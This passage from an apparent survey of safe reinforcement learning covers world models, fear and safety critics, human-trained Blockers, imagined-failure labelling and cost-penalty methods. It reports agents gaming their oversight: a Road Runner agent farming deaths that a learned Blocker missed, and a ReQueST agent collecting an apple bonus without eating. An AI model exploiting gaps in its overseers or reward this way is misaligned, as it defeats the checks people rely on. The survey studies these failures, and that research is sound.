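The proof uses the worst next state, but the code averages over the networks' predictions, so the theorem does not cover the algorithm as implemented. Thomas and colleagues report that averaging worked better, probably because the minimum was too cautious and hindered exploration. Suppose four of five networks predict that an action leads to a state worth 50, and the fifth predicts a crash worth −10.6. The average is about 38, so the agent would choose this action over one for which all five networks predict a state worth 30. If it used the minimum, it would choose the second action.

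Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Ant has four and Humanoid has a human shape. For these three, a violation means falling over. In Cheetah-no-flip, a running robot must keep its head off the ground. A violation ends the episode, so these tasks are closer to the pedestrian example than Safety Gym is. They also removed the usual bonus for staying upright, which would have rewarded safety indirectly.

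Over five runs per method, SMBPO earned similar or higher returns than four model-free safety methods "with a fraction of the violations". The paper plots the violation counts as curves but gives no totals. Plain MBPO, which uses the same model without the penalty, learned about as quickly but had more violations, so the model alone does not explain SMBPO's lower count. A horizon of ten steps worked slightly better than five.

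Later tests were less favourable to SMBPO. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) ran it on the same tasks, three times each for a million steps, and compared it with Recovery RL, which switches to a separate cautious policy when it predicts danger. In this test, Recovery RL also learned from demonstrations. The figures below are average reward per step divided by total violations, multiplied by 1,000, so higher is better.

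| Task | SMBPO | Recovery RL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 28.68 | 13.12 |
| Cheetah | 147.00 | 146.30 |
| Hopper | 5.74 | 7.10 |
| Humanoid | 0.69 | 0.71 |

These ratios roughly indicate the missing counts. An agent that averaged one unit of reward per step would have had about 7 violations on Cheetah, 35 on Ant, 170 on Hopper and 1,450 on Humanoid. At the same ratio, an agent that earned more reward would have had proportionally more violations. SMBPO's best result relative to its rival, on Ant, is also misleading because SMBPO failed to learn a good policy there, and an agent that attempts little can score well on this measure by rarely falling.

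Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, found that SMBPO did well on all four tasks, including Ant. But their own method, which learns to predict danger without a world model, did about as well overall. It was slightly worse on Ant and Cheetah and better on Hopper and Humanoid, though each method was run only three times, so small differences mean little. SMBPO does reduce accidents compared with the simpler methods, but it is much less clear that it needs imagined rollouts to do so.

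### A critic that sees past the horizon

The agent can imagine a few steps and use a cost critic to estimate the cost of the rest, so it doesn't have to imagine every step up to the accident. The critic learns to estimate an action's cost as its immediate cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If a state is costly, the estimate for the state before it rises, then the estimate for the one before that. Training on many short rollouts can therefore raise the estimated cost of states that are further from the accident than any single rollout reaches. SMBPO's critic learns the same way, but from reward and penalties combined.

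For disasters, the worst future moment may matter more than the total. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) trains a critic on short rollouts with the rule

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s,a)+\gamma\max\{h(s,a),\,Q_h(s',a')\}.$$

Here h measures how far the agent is past the safety limit, so it is negative while the agent is still within the limit. With γ close to 1, Q_h is close to the largest violation ahead. The car 8 metres from the pedestrian has an h of −8, but if it would still go 2 metres too far under the policy's best actions, Q_h is close to 2. The critic therefore marks the state as dangerous before the car reaches the pedestrian.

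A critic avoids some of the model's errors but adds its own. Because it learns from its own estimates of later states, a wrong estimate of a distant hazard can spread back to earlier states just as a correct one can. It also can estimate the harm of only those outcomes that occur in its real or imagined data.

### Distant goals in short stages

Some tasks require far more than ten steps of foresight because the goal is far away. A robot in a maze, for example, may have to move away from its goal to get around a wall. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, a method that divides such tasks between two policies. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal about ten steps ahead, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. The world model then only has to be accurate over the short distance between subgoals.

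The high-level policy uses a cost model, a network that estimates the probability that a proposed subgoal is safe. Gorbov and colleagues found that this estimate was not enough, because the policy could choose a safe spot that the robot could not easily reach from behind an obstacle. They added a self-adjusting penalty and a cost critic, which estimates the cost up to the end of the episode.

ITES trains its low-level policy on imagined rollouts. It imagines a random number of steps towards the subgoal and checks only whether the state it reaches is safe. On average, this measures the safety of the whole rollout, and it proved more stable than adding up the safety penalty for every imagined step. But a rollout with eight safe states and one collision still counts as 89 per cent safe, which may be acceptable if the agent brushes against a wall but not if it hits a person.

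Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on two mazes for the four-legged ant and on a robot arm that pushes an object. Each step in a danger zone adds a penalty of 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Task | Budget | ITES success | ITES cost | SafeDreamer success | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 0% | 216.3 |
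| Pushing arm | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 |

SafeDreamer kept its cost low in the C-shaped maze mainly by standing still. Most of ITES's advantage in reaching goals comes from the subgoals rather than its safety measures. HRAC, the hierarchical method ITES is based on, ignores cost and reached the goal in the C-shaped maze about as often. ITES's cost there was 42 per cent lower. Its average cost was within the limit in all three tasks, but in the C-shaped maze the standard deviation was 17.3, large enough that some runs may have exceeded the limit. The W-shaped maze allows 200 unsafe steps in a 500-step episode.

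Gorbov and colleagues also tested the imagined safety check without subgoals on a Safety Gym navigation task. The agent could look only ten steps ahead and had a much higher safety cost than the full method. They could not extend its horizon because the world model's predictions diverged.

An agent that uses subgoals still needs to make early mistakes. ITES first takes 30,000 random steps in the real environment to train its world model and cost model. In the C-shaped maze, the cost model then recognised only 20 to 30 per cent of the hazardous states, and it needed about 500,000 training steps to become reasonably accurate.

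## Predictors that learn to recognise a coming catastrophe

The cost model in ITES, which at first missed most hazards, is one of a family of predictors that estimate the chance of disaster directly from the current state. These predictors don't simulate the steps in between, so their errors don't compound along a rollout. But they have to learn from examples in which something went wrong or nearly did. The main designs date from 2016 to 2020 and differ mostly in where they get those examples.

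### Fear learned from past accidents

An agent that has learned to avoid accidents can forget how. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) studies this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action with a neural network trained on stored experience. Once the agent behaves safely, its old accidents make up less and less of that experience. Further training can then change the network's estimates for dangerous situations, and the agent starts entering them again. A larger penalty for accidents does not solve the problem, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the accident.

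Their remedy is a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. It needs someone, or some program, to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. The algorithm then puts the last k states before the catastrophe into a permanent store of dangerous states, and the earlier states of that episode into a store of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each. The DQN adjusts its value for the action it took towards the target

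$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1}).$$

The first two terms are the usual target, without a discount, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.5 and the fear model gives the next state a 0.8 chance of leading to catastrophe, the target falls by 0.4. The penalty therefore lowers the target when the agent approaches a catastrophe as well as when it reaches one.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple test called Adventure Seeker, in which a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary DQN soon learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it ended up always walking uphill. With k set to 5, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

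In Cart-Pole, where the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, a small k gave erratic results. In the bad runs, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues used a k of 20 instead. In general, k must be larger than H*, the longest delay between an irrecoverable state and the disaster, so that the store of dangerous states includes some from which the agent could still have escaped.

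Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The agent with the fear model earned more reward than the plain DQN in all three and lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it died about as often. They suspect that it had found a way to trade lives for points, which a fixed penalty allows whenever the points are worth more than the penalty.

"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" proves that a perfect fear model reduces performance only slightly if the best policy is rarely in danger. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward per step falls by at most λε, where λ is the weight of the fear penalty and ε is the probability that the best policy is in a dangerous state. For a λ of 40, as in Adventure Seeker, and an ε of 0.001, that is 0.04. But the paper closes with the example of a robot barber that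 earns more for a closer shave, where the best shave is just short of a catastrophe. The best policy for such a robot would often be in dangerous states, so ε would be large and the bound too loose to be informative.

### A person who blocks the action first

A person can often see an accident coming and stop it, which gives a predictor an example of danger without any harm. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and penalised the agent. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions from the recorded states and actions. Once it was accurate enough, it took over from the person and checked every later action with the game at full speed.

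Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers. Agents with oversight learned to play both games well without causing any catastrophes, whereas agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game.

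In Road Runner the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, and the Blocker only partly worked. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the easy first level, so the agent could gain reward from deaths that the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames it found a way to do this, by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which brought the rate down to one death per 10,000 frames, against one per 200 without oversight. The initial failure shows that a predictor's accuracy on recorded data can overstate its accuracy against an agent that gains reward from its mistakes.

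Saunders and colleagues also confirmed that agents forget. An agent that they penalised but did not block never stopped causing catastrophes. The blocked Pong agent still attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode after mastering the game. When the researchers turned off learning, the rate fell to 0.003, and it reached zero when the agent also always took its most probable action. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs the Blocker permanently.

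The labour is the main obstacle. The time a person must spend is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where t_human is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But the agent soon learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Had it started out that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching an agent explore the larger game Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year.

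They also chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction can prevent. A person watching the car, by contrast, would have to intervene while it could still stop in time, which requires judging speed and distance as well as noticing the pedestrian.

### Safety critics

A fear model needs a fixed window of k steps. A safety critic replaces the window with the same recursion as a cost critic, but counts only failures. Let c(s) be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that every failure ends the episode. The estimate is then

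$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\right].$$

If the agent has already failed, the second term vanishes and the estimate is 1. Otherwise, the estimate is γ times the average estimate for the next step. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a sum that weights the probability of failing exactly t steps from now by γ^t. With γ = 1, the sum is the probability of ever failing, because an episode can fail only once.

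With a smaller γ, the estimate also depends on how far off the failure is. If γ is 0.9, a certain crash three steps ahead scores 0.73 and one 20 steps ahead scores 0.12. A filter that rejects actions scoring above 0.2 would let the car take an action that makes a crash certain in 20 steps. It would start rejecting actions a few steps later, when braking could no longer help.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL, a method that gathers examples of failure by practising where failure is tolerable, such as in a simulator. These examples train a critic to estimate the risk of each action, which SQRL then uses on a harder task. It samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and picks among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

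The critic has to estimate an action's risk assuming that this filter will also screen later actions. Early in practice the agent acts almost at random, so even a careful action often leads to an accident a few steps later. A critic trained on all of that data would rate nearly every action as dangerous.

In simulation, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time with SQRL and about three times as often without the critic. When a robot hand had to turn a cube, SQRL dropped it less often than any other method, but an agent without the critic turned it better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute SQRL's weaker turning to excessive caution.

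Their safety guarantee assumes that the critic is exact and that the practice data cover every state and action in the new task. The second condition is hard to meet when the new task is meant to teach the agent something new.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) collected the first training examples for *Recovery RL* by staging accidents. They steered simulated agents towards the nearest obstacle, or added noise to a robot arm's movements when it was close enough to topple a block. They trained the critic on these examples before the agent began its task. When the agent proposes an action that is too risky, a separate recovery policy acts instead, solely to lower the risk. The task policy then learns as if its own proposal had produced the result, so it learns that dangerous proposals don't advance the task. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task.

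Thananjeyan and colleagues report that, across six simulated tasks, their method had 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it had three times as many as the next best method, though they ran each method only three times. These ratios count violations during learning, not the staged ones. In the block-lifting task, the method needed only about 1,000 of its 20,000 recorded transitions.

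In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't escape it. On the block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned world model did much better than one without, possibly because planning made up for some of the critic's errors. SQRL and the version of Recovery RL without a world model were two of the four model-free safety methods that Thomas and colleagues compared with SMBPO.

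### Overestimating the danger on purpose

Nothing in the recursion makes a critic err on the safe side. If most of its data are safe, it may give a low risk to an action that nobody has tried. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to overestimate, by minimising

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right].$$

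Here D is the stored data, π is the current policy and y is the value that the recursion gives. The last term fits the critic to the recursion. The term with weight α lowers the estimated risk of actions in the data and raises that of actions the policy would choose now. These two effects largely cancel when the policy repeats familiar actions, but when it proposes a new action, little in the data offsets the increase, so the critic gives that action a high risk estimate until the agent has evidence about it.

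*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) points out that the critic overestimates risk only on average. It can be too cautious on most roads and still underestimate the risk at one crossing.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a limit on the probability V that an episode under each new policy ends in failure:

$$V \le \chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right).$$

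The designer allows a failure probability of χ. ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the amount of overestimation, δ limits how much the policy can change in one update, and ε_C is the largest change in expected failure that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε_C at 0.01, the last term is about 14. Without overestimation (Δ = 0), the limit is therefore above 1 and doesn't constrain the failure probability. Overestimation can cancel the last term, but Δ would have to be about 0.14, several times the failure probability of 0.03 allowed in the main comparison.

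The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On simulated tasks that included walking and pushing a block, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. But the agent starts with no examples of failure unless someone supplies them. Even with χ set to zero, it failed quite often at first, and its failure rate took about 500 episodes to fall below the chosen limits. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent cannot avoid every failure if it learns about failure only from its own.

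### Missed disasters and false alarms

Overestimating danger reduces missed disasters but causes more false alarms, and how much those false alarms matter depends on how rare real danger is. The table uses the rates from Pong as a realistic example. It shows what happens in a million proposed actions if a filter catches 99 per cent of catastrophic actions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of safe ones.

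| | Early training (1 in 166 catastrophic) | Later training (1 in 100,000 catastrophic) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic actions | 6,024 | 10 |
| Missed | 60 | 0.1 |
| Safe actions blocked | 9,940 | 10,000 |
| Blocks that were justified | 3 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns. As the agent becomes safer, nearly all the filter's interventions become mistakes.

If the designers lower the threshold so that the filter catches 99.9 per cent of catastrophic actions but blocks 10 per cent of safe ones, then in later training it prevents 0.09 more disasters per million actions and blocks 90,000 more safe actions. That is a million more safe actions blocked for each additional disaster prevented. This could be worthwhile if a false alarm means light braking and a disaster means a death, but not if the blocked actions include the only way to finish the task.

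False alarms are also harder to correct than missed disasters. A missed disaster leads to an accident that becomes a training example, but when the filter blocks a safe action, the agent never finds out that the action was safe, so the mistake can persist.

Even measuring how many catastrophic actions a filter misses is hard. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent, testers would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. If one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, finding 300 would take about 30 million observations. A person labelling each observation in 0.8 seconds would need about 278 days, working nonstop.

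### Newer ways to supply the warnings

Recent work still uses these predictors, often as part of a larger system such as ITES. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) again uses fear as a reward signal that the agent produces itself, and draws on research into how the brain detects and suppresses fear.

Other work tries to reduce the heavy burden of supervision that Saunders and colleagues found. *UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that robot-learning methods with a person in the loop generally leave the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and choose the correction. It introduces a second agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy, to decide when to step in, choose the correction and return control. A person can still take over as a last resort. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis,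 Norman and colleagues (2026) consider constant oversight during training infeasible, and have people judge behaviour inside a learned world model instead.

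## Teaching an agent about danger with imagined failures

A predictor of danger needs examples of danger, which can come from real accidents, staged accidents or human interventions. A world model can also provide them by generating imagined accidents for a person to label. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method based on this idea.

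ReQueST starts with a world model and adds a reward model, a network that predicts the reward a person would give. The person labels each imagined step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several classifiers learn to predict the label c, and their average prediction p̄ gives the reward

$$\hat R(s,a,s')=\sum_{c}\bar p(c\,|\,s,a,s')\,R_c .$$

R_c is a fixed value for each label. In the navigation task described below, it was 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. A step with a 90 per cent chance of being good and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe therefore has a predicted reward of −0.1, which is slightly worse than a neutral step.

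### Choosing what to show the person

Labelling takes a person's time, and most random rollouts would teach the reward model little. ReQueST therefore searches for an imagined rollout τ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda \ln p(\tau).$$

J measures how useful a label would be, and p(τ) is the probability that the world model gives the rollout. A large λ keeps the rollout realistic, but if λ is zero, the search may return a sequence of events that could never happen. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J and generate a separate rollout for each.

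*Uncertainty.* The rollout should contain steps on which the m classifiers disagree:

$$J_u(\tau)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{KL}\big[p_i(c\,|\,x_t)\,\|\,\bar p(c\,|\,x_t)\big].$$

Here x_t is step t of the rollout's T steps, and KL again measures the difference between two distributions. As with ensembles of world models, J_u is zero when the classifiers all give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are fifty-fifty.

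*High predicted reward.* The rollout should look as good as possible to the reward model:

$$J_+(\tau)=\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\tau}\hat R(s,a,s').$$

If the person then labels it neutral or unsafe, the label corrects a mistake that the agent would otherwise have exploited.

The *low predicted reward* objective, J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ), directs the search towards the behaviour that the reward model rates worst. This supplies examples of danger that careful behaviour rarely produces.

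*Novelty.* The rollout should be unlike the set D of rollouts that the person has already labelled:

$$J_n(\tau)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau'\in D}\frac{1}{|\tau||\tau'|}\sum_{s\in\tau,\,s'\in\tau'}e^{-\|f(s)-f(s')\|}.$$

Here |τ| is the length of τ, and f compresses a state into a short code. A pair of states contributes −1 to the average if they are identical and almost nothing if they are very different.

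### What the model already contained

The main safety result comes from a simple navigation task on a square map with a goal and a trap. During training the agent starts in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right corner, close to the trap, and must go around it to reach the goal. A program that knew the true labels replaced the person.

ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, although the agent had never visited one, and the trained agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared it with agents that could show the simulated person only what they had actually done in training. These agents almost never came near the trap, so their reward models classified none of the unsafe states correctly, and the agents crashed in 75 per cent of the tests.

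But this task didn't use a learned world model. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand, setting the next position to the current position plus the chosen movement and some noise. Each query was a single step from the starting corner to any point on the map, with λ at zero. Most of these steps were impossible, because a real step could cover at most a hundredth of the map's width. They designed the task as a check in which λ = 0 should work best and strictly realistic queries should fail. The result shows that a person asked about every part of a map will point out the trap. It gives no evidence that a model trained on safe experience can depict danger correctly, because the queries here showed only positions on a map, with no details that could be wrong.

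ReQueST used a learned world model in Car Racing, a video game in which the car should stay on the road. The model learned from driving without a person in control, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that this stage may include visits to unsafe states. They reply that one model can serve any number of later tasks, so this stage need not be repeated for each one, and that designers could instead train the model on safe demonstrations or records of past failures. In this game, strictly realistic queries worked best, and leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance most. The car rarely left the road in useful ways by chance, so ReQueST had to search for such cases.

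Imagined queries helped most when the test differed from training. When Reddy and colleagues tested the navigation agent from its usual starting corner, ReQueST did no better than the methods that learned from real behaviour.

### A world model learned from careful people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people and a world model learned from mostly safe behaviour. The agent has a first-person view of a simulated arena and up to 900 steps to eat three apples, one of which is behind a gate. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the agent must not touch two red blocks. An ordinary learning agent is rewarded according to the distance between the blocks, so it can collect a high reward by pushing them apart without eating anything.

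Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere but never to fall or touch a block. Their 15,000 recordings were used to train the world model. Labelling imagined clips took only another ten hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to its minimum as soon as the agent came close to the edge or a block. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 came from searches for clips with high or low predicted reward.

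For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained R2D2, a standard model-free agent, with a penalty for falling. Even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and those that happened during training were all contractors' mistakes. The finished ReQueST agent made very few errors, but it ate only two of the three apples on average, while R2D2 ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its episodes. In the other version of the task, R2D2 learned to push the blocks apart. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, although its agent touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

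Most of the agent's failures came from poor images. Apples flickered in and out, and long rollouts sometimes became a jumble of colours. The agent also exploited a rule that the researchers had written by hand. The curves rewarded being near an apple, so the researchers added a bonus for eating one, which the agent received whenever its predicted reward rose high and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning away without eating it.

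The method was also far from ready for a real robot. Planning one 15-second episode took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena itself, which they say would not be possible in a real application. The reported training violations exclude any falls in those runs.

### Comparisons with a reason attached

People must wait while ReQueST searches for clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured over three minutes per 50-step clip in Car Racing, and their best ReQueST agent needed 75 clips, or about four hours of computing. Their method, DROPJ, lets a person drive inside the world model instead. Ten imagined episodes of 30 seconds each were enough, and the person deliberately drove off the road in some of them.

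DROPJ then shows people pairs of short clips. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) had already used comparisons between imagined clips, but DROPJ also records whether safety was the reason for the choice. The person first says whether each clip is safe, and chooses the better one only if both are. The label μ is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the first is better, and 0.5 if they are equally good or both unsafe. It is 0.25 if both are safe and the second is better, and 0 if only the second is safe.

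If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the reward model gives the first clip a probability P of being the better one, and training minimises the loss L:

$$P=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},\qquad L=-\mu\ln P-(1-\mu)\ln(1-P).$$

The loss is lowest when P equals μ. For a label of 0.75, that happens when R₁ exceeds R₂ by ln 3, or about 1.1. For a label of 1, no finite difference is large enough, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. An ordinary preference therefore has a limited effect on the reward, while the effect of a preference based on safety can grow until it outweighs the others. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a related argument as a theorem, but it concerns only how strongly each answer influences training and sets no limit on how often the car will leave the road.

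The safety answers made the car more careful. With 500 comparisons, which took a person about 66 minutes, DROPJ spent significantly less time on the grass than the same method without the safety questions. It slowed down for bends, so it earned less reward. When a second person labelled the clips, the car stayed off the grass throughout ten test episodes and earned about three quarters as much reward as a model-free agent trained on the game's true reward. That agent had spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning.

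Kazantzidis and colleagues report no unsafe states during DROPJ's training, because all of it takes place inside the world model. That excludes the 600 real episodes from which the world model learned. A person drove most of them carefully but sometimes made the car do something unsafe on purpose. The researchers recommend including such examples, from past failures or controlled tests such as letting a vehicle roll gently into a foam barrier.

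The method is more sensitive to wrong answers about safety than to other wrong answers. Changing 60 per cent of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little harm. When the errors affected pairs with an unsafe clip, the car tolerated error rates of up to about 10 per cent but failed badly above 15 per cent. The two people who labelled the clips disagreed on only about 2 per cent of these pairs when both gave an answer.

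A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, with a separate weight for each danger. Slightly lowering the weight for hitting other cars caused more collisions, as expected, but the agent's car also hit more potholes because the collisions knocked it into them. Designers cannot always adjust one kind of safety without affecting another.

### When the model gets the accident wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a world model trained on safe behaviour may depict danger incorrectly, so that people label events that could never happen. Rahtz and colleagues tested this by removing every recording that contained an unsafe state, training a new world model on the rest and having contractors label a new set of clips. The finished agents were about as safe as before in both versions of the task.

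This is the best evidence that an agent can learn about a danger that is absent from its data. The method probably works because the contractors gave the lowest score to being near an edge as well as to falling, and careful players often walk near edges. The agent learns to stay away from the edge, so the model doesn't have to depict the fall correctly.

Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that some dangers come without visible warning. If a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, the cup is safe until the gripper opens. They suggest that the robot might learn from reward alone to keep its gripper closed, but add that this won't always be enough. In their own task, the blocks were on the way to the apples, so the agent had to learn to avoid the blocks.

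Danger can also be hard to judge even when the agent can be seen approaching it. The reward model in the apple task receives one image at a time, and a single image does not show speed. For example, a pedestrian 8 metres ahead is in little danger from a car at walking pace but cannot escape one travelling at 10 metres per second. Kazantzidis and colleagues reduce this problem by also giving the reward model the world model's memory of earlier steps.

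People can deal with some errors because they are obvious. Kazantzidis and colleagues let labellers skip unclear clips. Both labellers skipped 172 of 600 comparisons, partly because the images were distorted and partly because the right answer was debatable. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to score a clip as zero if it was too blurry to understand. A harmless view of a wall also scored zero, so this rule could teach the agent that a badly drawn hazard is harmless.

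Convincing errors are worse because nobody has a reason to skip them. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a test suite for robot world models, a real robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the world model generates a successful lift with no visible flaw. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data made up mostly of successes and calls the general pattern optimism bias. A person who labelled that clip would mark a failing action as good.

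Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how common such errors are. They altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by loosening the robot's grip, and carried out the altered actions to see which failed. On a real arm that had to pick up and place a cup, a model fine-tuned only on successes predicted something closer to success than to failure for 90 per cent of the failing actions. Adding the verified failures and the altered attempts that still succeeded to the training data reduced this to 33 per cent. Each figure is based on only 30 failing attempts. In a set of simulated tasks, the same change cut false predictions of success from 80 to 30 per cent, but wrong predictions of failure rose from 31 to 38 per cent.

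*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) offers some evidence against the objection. Its world model, fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, produced realistic failures such as stopping short of an object or drifting away after touching it. But the evidence is selected examples rather than a measured error rate, and the model may have learned about failure from its pretraining data.

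These results are compatible with the success of Rahtz and colleagues. Their agent could learn to avoid an edge from images of the ground nearby, whereas a robot's grasp can fail because of a small difference that a model trained on successes never needed to represent. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained robot models on simulated grasps, many of which failed. The best model predicted the object's movement only 10.4 per cent more accurately than a method that assumed nothing moved, and two models were less accurate than that method.

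Designers can get the missing failures from controlled real trials, as Xu and colleagues did, or from a conventional simulator. When Xu and colleagues compared equal numbers of failures, the model learned to separate success from failure much better from altered versions of successful attempts than from new failures by the robot's own policy. Zhao and colleagues used a simulator to shift, rotate and mistime successful grasps, which reduced one model's error in predicting object movement by 28 per cent. Their method requires someone to build a simulator, which ReQueST was meant to make unnecessary.

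As a cheaper option for the porcelain cup, Rahtz and colleagues suggest letting the robot drop plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this kind of transfer, as their training reduced the error by 35 per cent on objects it had not included. However, they measured how objects move, and a model can learn from plastic cups how a cup falls without learning that porcelain breaks.

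## Optimising reward under a cost limit inside the model: SafeDreamer and its relatives

An agent that can predict cost still has to decide how much reward to give up to avoid it. The constrained Markov decision process defines the goal but not how to reach it. Most methods either penalise cost and increase the penalty until the agent stays within the limit, or generate many plans and discard those whose predicted cost is too high. SafeDreamer, which Huang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2024, has three variants: one filters plans, one trains a policy with a cost penalty, and one combines a filter with a penalty.

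### A price on cost

The self-adjusting fine that Ray and colleagues added to PPO is an example of the Lagrangian method. It looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where J_R is the policy's reward return, J_C is its cost return, d is the budget and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and the minimum has no floor, because a higher λ always makes the total worse. No such policy can be the solution. If the policy is under budget, the bracket is negative and the minimum is at λ = 0, so the agent pays nothing for cost it is allowed to incur.

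In practice, the algorithm changes the price a little after each round of training:

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big).$$

Suppose a robot can cross a cluttered floor quickly, with a reward of 29 and a cost of 60 per episode, or carefully, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 20. The cost budget is 25 and the step size α is 0.002. In each round, the robot uses whichever policy has the higher reward after subtracting λ times the cost, so it switches to the careful one when λ passes 0.225.

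| Round | Price at the start | Policy | Cost | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 60 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.07 | fast | 60 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | fast | 60 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | fast | 60 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.28 | careful | 20 | 0.27 |
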